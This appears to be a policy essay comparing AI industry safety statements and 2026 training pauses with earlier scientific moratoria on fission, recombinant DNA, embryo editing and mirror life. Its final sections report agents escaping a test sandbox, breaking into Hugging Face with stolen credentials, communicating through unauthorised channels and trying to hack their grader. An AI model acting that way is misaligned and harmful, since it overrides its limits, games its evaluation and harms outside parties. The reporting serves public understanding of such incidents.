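Companies also decide for themselves when their promises apply. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the models had shown capabilities that OpenAI's policy calls "critical". OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. Nolan reported at the end of July that OpenAI had not confirmed that its models had reached the critical level.

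In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations urged the Senate to replace voluntary promises with standards that the government sets and enforces. They welcomed the companies' recent moves towards transparency but wrote that the companies decide how far these go.

Thirteen days later President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed another voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", although nobody can enforce it in court.

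On paper, the accord is stronger than the 2023 commitments because it has an external auditor, but much depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and publish. Trump had said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). After only a few days, it is too early to judge whether the companies are keeping their word.

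### When an agreement to be careful is illegal

Companies may also prefer statements to commitments because competition law restricts what rivals can promise each other. If five AI companies agreed to wait two months before every release, they might look like a cartel, because customers would get new models later and no company would have to fear losing customers to the other four.

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a bare agreement among rivals to fix prices or limit output without asking whether it did any good. Safety is a weak defence. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because companies can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

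Under American law, any company may still decide on its own to keep outside tests. Rivals may usually share safety research or help write technical standards, since courts weigh the benefits of such cooperation against any harm to competition. They may also jointly ask the government for regulation, because the law protects petitions even when the signatories would profit. The employees who asked Washington for help in July 2026 therefore faced much less legal risk than five companies would face if they promised one another to slow down.

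European Union law forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. It allows an exception if an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let makers of most of the washing machines sold in Europe agree to stop making the least efficient ones. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

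An agreement to keep outside tests resembles the washing machine case because it sets a minimum standard. An agreement to slow the development of more capable models would be harder to defend because it directly limits technical development. The companies could reply that they wanted to reduce a danger, whereas the car makers had held back a cleaner technology. No court has decided how much that difference matters.

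Public announcements can raise competition concerns even when companies have made no agreement. Large container shipping lines used to announce price increases on their websites and in the trade press several weeks ahead. They stated the increase but not the full price, and they could change or withdraw it later. Partly because the announcements were not binding, the European Commission worried that they gave customers little information but let the lines test whether rivals would follow. In 2016 it closed the case without finding that anyone had broken the law, after 14 lines promised that for three years they would announce fuller prices, no more than 31 days ahead, and be bound by the announced figures as maximum prices.

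The US Federal Trade Commission has treated remarks on a single earnings call as an invitation to collude. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which published coupon inserts for newspapers, used the call to describe the terms on which the company would end a price war with its only rival. Valassis settled in 2006. Airlines' talk of "capacity discipline" raised similar suspicions.

A warning that skipping tests is dangerous carries much less legal risk than these announcements, because it informs the public about a hazard and reveals no plans about prices or output. The risk grows as a statement includes more detail about what each company will do and what it expects from the others, but a rival in an assurance game most needs that information. A conditional promise is especially risky, since "we will wait if you wait" is close to what Valassis said.

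Amodei's proposed waiver from competition law would remove this risk. Any company may legally slow down alone, as David Sacks said in September 2026, but a waiver would let rivals openly discuss slowing down together, and perhaps agree on penalties. They would still need a reason to trust one another. Aiden Gomez worries about a few dominant companies setting the rules. There would be less reason for this worry if the waiver covered only a named practice, such as two months of outside testing, and if smaller developers and competition officials took part in the talks.

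Nobody could grant such a waiver quickly. The Justice Department can say that it doesn't intend to sue over a plan, but customers could still sue for triple their losses. Full protection would require an act of Congress, which wouldn't apply in Europe. Trump, who would normally have to sign the act, said that month that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

In the meantime, a company that doesn't want to commit can blame competition law, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the law is the real obstacle. But they can ask the company for promises it could lawfully make alone, such as publishing the results of outside tests before each release.

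## Scientists who warned before a practice spread

University scientists can usually agree to put off an experiment without running into competition law, and some have done so openly. CFC sprays and cigarettes were already in millions of homes when researchers warned about them. Four other warnings came before a practice had spread, or even before anyone could carry it out. Unlike the 2023 Statement, which only warned, all four included a request, and in two cases scientists also gave up work of their own.

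### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1940

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released two neutrons and both split other nuclei, the number of splits would double at every step, and the eightieth step alone would use up about half a kilogram of uranium. Whether such a chain reaction was possible depended largely on how many neutrons a split released, which nobody had measured. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, feared that published measurements would help Nazi Germany build a bomb, so the practice he wanted to prevent was publishing them.

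On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group working on fission in Paris. In his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he told Joliot that physicists in England, France and America should discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if fission released neutrons. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the letter was more tentative: Szilard raised the possibility of holding back results and said he would cable if he and his colleagues agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French group reported that fission releases neutrons.

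Szilard again proposed secrecy just after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi had answered "Nuts!" the first time, but he now agreed to follow the majority, and the Columbia physicists asked *Physical Review* to hold their papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a proposal to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the results privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington working on fission promised to cooperate.

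Joliot's group refused, replying that the proposal was reasonable but too late because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since that work concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Smyth gives a slightly different reason in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project. He writes that one American letter had gone to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement.

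Weart found further reasons in interviews and letters. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and the group thought a bomb was many years away. They feared losing credit for their discoveries, and with it the money for research on nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them.

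The physicists had good reason to doubt one another, since a single paper from any laboratory would have revealed the result. They could reassure one another only through private messages. They could hardly have published a joint appeal, because it would have shown German scientists what to look for.

On 22 April 1939 the French group published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper led scientists in Germany to write to the War Office and the education ministry about uranium, and helped start official research in Britain. Szilard's appeal had delayed the Columbia papers by a few weeks at most.

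A year later American physicists did stop publishing on fission. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin joined a committee of the National Research Council and wrote to journal editors asking them to send papers on fission to his group before printing them. He said he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note acknowledging the authors' public spirit. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to around June. Within weeks of starting, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

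The war is the obvious explanation for why Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed. Germany was defeating France, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed Breit's procedure six months earlier. Breit also had two practical advantages over Szilard. A few editors could stop a paper that its authors wanted to print, and physicists who waited could expect credit later.

Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, but they did not publish the figure. The Germans wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbs too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is only a guess, since the German project might have failed anyway.

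The silence may also have alerted the Soviets to Western work on a bomb. According to a popular biographical note, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the physicist Georgy Flerov was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he saw recent foreign journals. He noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Ptak, a bookseller who writes on the history of science, cites a similar claim from Igor Golovin, who worked with the head of the Soviet project. Golovin said that the lack of any American response to a discovery by Flerov helped convince the Soviets that America was building a bomb.

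Both accounts are second-hand, and Soviet officials had other clues. Maslov's (1941) proposal for military use of atomic energy, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, cited recent research, mostly published abroad. Published papers had therefore alerted at least one Soviet scientist to the possibility a year before Flerov noticed their absence.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

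In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They usually copied the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal *Science*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

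- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when such bacteria did not already have these traits in nature.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked scientists to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee that would study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they had little evidence of danger and that the delay would mean giving up some worthwhile science.

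The letter came close to a commitment, because its eleven signatories asked others to "join with" them in holding back. The signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the method. Because the people with the greatest lead were giving up some of it, rivals had less reason to suspect that the letter was only meant to slow others down.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but that the pause was "universally observed". Russo's *Another Asilomar?* calls the pause only "widely accepted". Russo's description is safer, because nobody inspected laboratories and a secret experiment might have left no public trace. But few laboratories had mastered the method, their members knew one another, and a researcher who broke the pause would have gained little from a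 result they couldn't publish.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met with lawyers and others at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to the organisers' statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants were particularly concerned with whether the pause should end. They decided that most of the work could resume with safeguards matched to the risk, but that scientists should still not attempt the most dangerous experiments. Most of the deferred work was therefore delayed by about seven months.

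NIH had set up the advisory committee in October 1974, and in June 1976 it issued guidelines that prohibited some experiments and specified how laboratories should contain the rest. The guidelines applied to research that NIH funded, so a laboratory that ignored them risked its grant. In 1977 it came out that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, had used a type of bacterial DNA before NIH certified it. They said they had destroyed the material, and they repeated the work with an approved type. The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money, although many followed them.

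NIH's influence is hard to separate from the letter's, because NIH acted on a request in the letter. During the first seven months it had no detailed rules to enforce, so the scientists' own restraint deserves most of the credit for that period. But they could already foresee that NIH would write rules, and researchers who depended on its grants had good reason not to embarrass it.

The deferral was also unusually easy to accept. It covered two narrow types of experiment and left the same laboratories plenty of other work, and scientists could expect to reconsider it at a planned meeting. Many of them also hoped that regulating themselves would discourage politicians from regulating them. Most biologists later came to think the danger was much smaller than they had feared, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979.

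### Heritable genome editing, 2015 to 2018

Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, also helped organise a summit on human gene editing in Washington in December 2015. By then, scientists could change genes in living cells far more accurately than before. A child who grew from an edited embryo could pass the changes on to later generations.

*On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), the statement of the summit's twelve organisers, supported research on embryos as long as nobody used an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. The organisers said that editing embryos for reproduction would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the use was appropriate. Even then, it would need regulatory oversight. They asked the academies hosting the summit to create a permanent forum to recommend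 guidelines and help countries coordinate.

These were a warning and a request, and no clinic or researcher made any promise. But the audience included the people best placed to influence the field. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was one of the four hosts, and two of the twelve organisers worked in China.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He said he wanted to protect them from HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had a simple way to prevent a father from infecting his child at conception, so editing was clearly not the only way to protect the twins.

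He Jiankui had started recruiting couples in 2017, little more than a year after the statement, and several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy. Michael Deem, his former doctoral supervisor at Rice University, told the Associated Press that he was present when couples gave their consent. Stephen Quake, Matthew Porteus and William Hurlbut of Stanford had discussed the idea with He. Stanford later cleared them of misconduct and said they had expressed serious concerns. In April 2018, He e-mailed the Nobel laureate Craig Mello about the pregnancy. Mello objected to the work and asked not to be kept informed, but remained an adviser to one of He's companies for several more months.

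Several people therefore knew that a colleague was breaking the norm, and some told him so, but none of them warned the public. The 2015 statement hadn't said whom they should tell. Its authors had hoped for a forum, and a forum with a confidential reporting channel might have given those who knew a way to report him. Some of those people may also have assumed that He wouldn't go through with it, or that his own institution already knew.

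The wording may also have contributed. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing might be permissible under strict conditions. Critics complained that the committee had dropped the demand for societal consensus. Someone who wanted to go ahead could read the change as permission, though He Jiankui's trial fell far short of the committee's conditions.

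In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of a second summit, then meeting in Hong Kong, called He's work irresponsible and reaffirmed the earlier position. His university dismissed him in January 2019, and in December a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. By then a third edited child had been born to another couple. In March 2019, 18 scientists called for a worldwide moratorium. Four of them had helped organise the 2015 summit, which suggests that they no longer found its wording strong enough. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

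In the five years after the third birth, nobody else announced a baby born from an edited embryo, even though the equipment was cheap and thousands of clinics worked with embryos. Factors other than the warnings may explain this. Many countries had banned the practice before 2015, and since December of that year American law has prevented the regulator from considering applications for such trials. Doctors could also spare most families an inherited disease by screening embryos, without the risks of editing them. He Jiankui's prison sentence probably deterred more people than either summit statement did.

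Other scientists' refusal to edit embryos can even encourage someone to break the norm, because it makes him more certain of being first. He Jiankui seems to have expected acclaim, but he became notorious. Private money also lets scientists bypass public funders. In 2025 at least two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced plans to research embryo editing.

### Mirror life, from 2024

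Many molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make individual mirror-image molecules, and some are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some biologists hoped to eventually build a mirror-image bacterium.

In December 2024 a large group of scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror-image bacterium could be catastrophic. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* summarises their reasoning. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by their shape, so they might not detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it, and most existing antibiotics would probably not work. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants. The group also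 published a 299-page technical report. They could not prove most of these effects without creating the organism, but their arguments rested on known biology.

The group wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless convincing evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The group recommended halting any current work towards mirror bacteria and urged funders not to support it, according to TSL, a British plant research institute whose scientists advised on the risks. The group didn't object to research on mirror-image molecules.

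The warning was persuasive because of who gave it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the group included scientists who had received a $3 million grant from the US National Science Foundation in 2019 for work on mirror cells. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a member of the group, told Zimmer (2024) of the New York Times that she and her colleagues had decided to abandon their work: "We're not going to do it."

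This is the clearest change of conduct in any of the four cases, because the researchers named the project and said why they were dropping it. But they probably changed their minds because of the evidence they had studied, before they published anything, so only changes in other people's conduct can count as effects of the published warning. Adamala's group also gave up less than it might seem, because success was at least ten years away by the warning's estimate and the group could go on building cells with ordinary molecules.

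Organisers then held a series of meetings. Stanford University (2024) had announced plans for events at Asilomar, Paris, Manchester and Singapore. According to slides presented to the National Academies, nobody at a conference in early 2025 argued that the benefits of mirror life outweighed the risks. People who think the danger is exaggerated may be less likely to attend, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds.

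Agreement from critics of other restrictions is more persuasive. In *More tedium to call out*, Wain-Hobson describes Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall as fierce supporters of experiments that give dangerous microbes new abilities. Yet in a June 2026 paper he discusses, they concluded that making mirror organisms fails their test of acceptable research.

Funders have taken the strongest action. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several US funders confirmed they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, or told researchers in related fields to avoid enabling it. The main British public funder only added the subject to a list of research that people might misuse.

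In March 2026 a scientific board advising the UN Secretary-General called the risks of mirror organisms extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum. A UNESCO bioethics committee joined the calls for a moratorium. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report prohibited work can lose their existing grants and go up to five years without federal life sciences funding.

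The government wrote this policy to carry out a May 2025 order about experiments that make microbes more dangerous, so the warning was probably not the main reason for it. Mirror organisms appear only in a footnote to the definition, but that footnote would be hard to explain without the warning, since hardly anyone outside the field had discussed the danger before then. Scientists who want to prevent something may do well to have a clear description of it ready when a government is already writing rules.

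The policy doesn't cover privately funded work at institutions that take no federal money, or designs made purely on a computer. Agencies have until January 2027 to explain how they will apply it. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter rules, thinks it could be either too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same article reports that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life, and that scientists disagreed about a ban.

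Much of the disagreement is about which research to oppose. The slides for the National Academies oppose any research meant to establish "key enabling technologies" for mirror life. But JCVI's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the American institute that built the first bacterial cell with a synthetic genome, recommends continuing research on mirror molecules because it doesn't directly enable creating mirror bacteria. A laboratory could learn to make ever larger mirror-image parts while sincerely claiming to support the warning. Work on ordinary synthetic cells continues too. In 2026 researchers at Adamala's university reported a cell assembled from non-living ingredients that could grow and divide for a few generations, and some of what they learned might help someone build a mirror version.

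Nobody can yet create a mirror organism, so the fact that none exists doesn't show whether the warning has worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a summary of a 2026 report by the research organisation RAND, warns that some scientists may go ahead regardless and that there may be few reliable signs beforehand. Unlike Szilard, RAND's researchers oppose secrecy, which they think would be impossible and destabilising. They want America to work openly with China and other scientific powers.

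### Which features go with delay

| | Who could act | Cost of waiting | Whether others could see a breach | Control by funders | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on fission | A few laboratories in several countries | Credit for discoveries and money for further work | Yes, as soon as a paper appeared | Little, but journal editors could refuse to print | Journal censorship from 1940 |
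| Recombinant DNA | A few specialised laboratories | About seven months for most of the work | Mostly through colleagues or publication | Strong in the United States | NIH guidelines, 1976 |
| Heritable genome editing | Any skilled team with access to a fertility clinic | The fame of being first | Often not until a birth | Weak, since He raised his own money | Chinese criminal law, 2021 |
| Mirror life | A few specialised laboratories | Low, with success at least a decade away | Few early signs | Strong over public research, weak over private | US federal funding ban, 2026 |

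The clearest cases of scientists holding back are recombinant DNA and mirror life. In both, few laboratories could do the work, they had little to lose by waiting, and most depended on public funders. The researchers who were furthest ahead also gave up their own experiments, which countered the suspicion that they only wanted to slow their rivals. The appeals of 1939 and 2015 each lacked at least one of these conditions. Joliot expected to lose credit and funding if he waited, and He Jiankui did not need a grant from anyone.

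The ease of seeing a breach is not linked to delay in the same way. Everyone could see when a physicist published, yet the physicists' plan to withhold results collapsed within days of reaching Paris. The harm a single breach could do mattered more there. Once one group had published the number of neutrons released in fission, the others protected nothing by keeping quiet. If one laboratory had secretly broken the 1974 pause, the rest would still have reduced the risk by waiting. When He Jiankui broke the norm on embryo editing, other scientists defended it more firmly than before.

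Some kind of rule followed in all four cases. NIH's guidelines replaced a pause that scientists were already observing, and the American funding ban came before anyone could make a mirror organism. The journals' censorship and the Chinese law both came after somebody had done what the warning was meant to prevent. He Jiankui's conduct clearly prompted the Chinese law, but the physicists adopted censorship mainly because of the war.

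These patterns could be misleading, because the features that are associated with delay also make a warning less necessary. With only four cases, almost any feature that two of them share will seem to matter.

The cases can't show how often warnings succeed either. Historians remember them because they were dramatic, and are less likely to record a warning that everyone ignored or one that prevented something before anyone had heard of it. Even if the cases were a random sample and three of them counted as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Counting three would also be generous, because at least one of them would have to be either a secrecy plan that needed a world war to work or a mirror-life warning that nobody has yet been able to test.

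## Public statements about AI risk, 2023 to 2026

The biologists who signed the 1974 letter could put off two kinds of experiment and keep their laboratories busy with others. AI companies would find it harder to put off building more capable models, because that is most of what they do. Between March 2023 and September 2026, campaigners, scientists and the companies' own staff published six prominent texts about AI's dangers. (A seventh, the 2025 paper on keeping models' reasoning readable, concerned a single technical practice.)

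### Two texts in 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that developers could continue other AI research and keep selling existing products. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture.

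The Future of Life Institute argued in its letter that society had paused dangerous technologies before, citing human cloning and changes to the human germline in a footnote. He Jiankui had already broken the pause on germline changes.

The *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. It contained no specific demands, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The Center for AI Safety's list of signatories also includes professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so rivals could see that the concern was not only Western.

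### From prohibition to preparation

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. The Future of Life Institute, which organised this statement too, set two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition resembles the "broad societal consensus" that the organisers of the 2015 genome editing summit asked for, and again nobody said who would judge whether it had been met.

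More than 700 people signed at the launch, including five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The three company heads who had signed the 2023 Statement did not sign this one.

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed a letter on AI-assisted bioweapons in June 2026, as Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* reports. So did Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta. The signatories warned that a lack of knowledge has kept most people from making biological weapons, and that AI might weaken this barrier. They asked legislators to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, check their customers and keep records. These rules would impose costs on another industry, not on AI companies, which may help explain why rivals found it easy to agree.

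In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress if necessary. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

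thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. These shares are small, but thezvi thinks a far larger share of the best-known researchers signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Musk's xAI was the one conspicuous absence. In akrolsmir's saved copy of the list, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so some people who supported even this mild request didn't want their colleagues to know.

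The signatories also disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. But it became common knowledge that both wanted the option to slow down.

Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that favours stopping the race, thought the wording encouraged misreading. He suspected the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes break into other companies' systems, while many signatories meant AI that could replace humanity.

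Some readers made the opposite mistake of overstating the staff's request. Gold's CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by saying that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". A company that relied on CNN's report would have expected more restraint from its rivals than their staff had asked for.

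### Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, the head of Anthropic wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

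He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with legal help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

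Anthropic promised only the first step, and Amodei specified that pacing did not mean halting training.

Sam Altman agreed the same day that companies needed to slow down, and said OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella wanted mechanisms to make the idea "more than just talk".

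| Text | Danger named | Action requested | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Risks to society from systems beyond GPT-4 | A six-month halt in training them | None |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Human extinction | None beyond making the risk a global priority | None |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Implied by the conditions for lifting the ban | A ban on developing superintelligence | None |
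| Bioweapons letter, June 2026 | AI-assisted biological attacks | Laws on screening DNA orders | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI research accelerating out of control | US support for tools to slow progress | None |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Loss of control, misuse and economic disruption | Coordination among companies, then governments | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators |

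### What followed the 2023 texts

No leading company announced a pause in response to the March letter. Google said in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, which it released that December as a competitor to GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July, less than four months after signing it. The closest the letter came to success was in April, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He was criticising the letter when he said this, so OpenAI was probably following its existing plans.

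Amodei argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying them for clues about later models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the letter failed partly because companies had little to gain from waiting. His argument is less convincing for work that didn't require powerful models, since companies and governments could have spent 2023 arranging the outside access that he proposed three years later.

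After the Statement, three AI companies published their first safety policies: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs. The next month, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at a summit in Britain that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Much of this was under way before the Statement. The White House had met the heads of leading AI companies in early May. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, discussed existential threats with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei six days before they signed. TIME noted that the G7 countries were about to discuss technical standards for AI and that the European Union was already working on its AI Act. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could easily have prompted both the Statement and the governments'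 activity.

The Statement's clearest effect was on what politicians said. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. A warning from the companies' own heads may have made it easier for officials to discuss extinction without seeming eccentric. That changed what people could assume about one another, but it didn't oblige any company to delay releasing a model. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

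There is even less sign that the 2025 Statement slowed anyone. By Amodei's account, progress sped up the following summer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research-only model. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and the models were not supposed to have internet access.

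The agents found a previously unknown flaw in software that connected their test environment to outside resources. They used it to gain further privileges until they reached a machine with internet access. They concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test and broke into its systems with stolen credentials and further exploits. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them.

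The break-in came shortly before both the July letter and the training pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic starts moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security and related work |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents, and says so publicly that week |
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* |
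| 30 July | Anthropic reports that its models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents |
| 4 August | Britain's AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training |
| 31 August | Anthropic discloses its own pauses |

Neither company stopped all its work. For two weeks, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned such run while it tried smaller ones, and later wrote that it had restarted the large run on 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* rightly calls this narrower than the word "pause" implies.

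Anthropic suspended its riskiest reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to OODA Loop. It also stopped letting outsiders test the hacking abilities of unreleased models, and briefly stopped running such tests itself.

### Did the letter or the incidents cause the pauses?

The pauses began within weeks of a letter about slowing down, but its signatories had not asked any company to pause, and the companies gave other reasons. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

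The scope of the pause also fits the incidents better than the letter. The companies suspended the kinds of training and testing that could produce another break-in. If the letter, which was about AI automating AI research, had been the main cause, we might expect them to have restricted that automation instead.

Comparing companies gives a third reason to doubt the letter's influence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists the companies that had reported agents escaping from tests. On 2 September, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as only the second leading company to reveal a pause.

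| Company | Signatures in the 28 July copy | Reported escapes | Revealed a training pause by 2 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | Yes | Yes |
| Google | 191 | None in Axios' list | No |
| Meta | 62 | Yes | No |

Employees of all four companies signed, but only two companies revealed pauses, and both had let agents attack outsiders. We would expect this pattern if those attacks mattered most in the decisions to pause. However, four companies is a very small sample, and the two that paused also had the most signatures. Google or Meta could also have paused something without announcing it, as Anthropic did for weeks.

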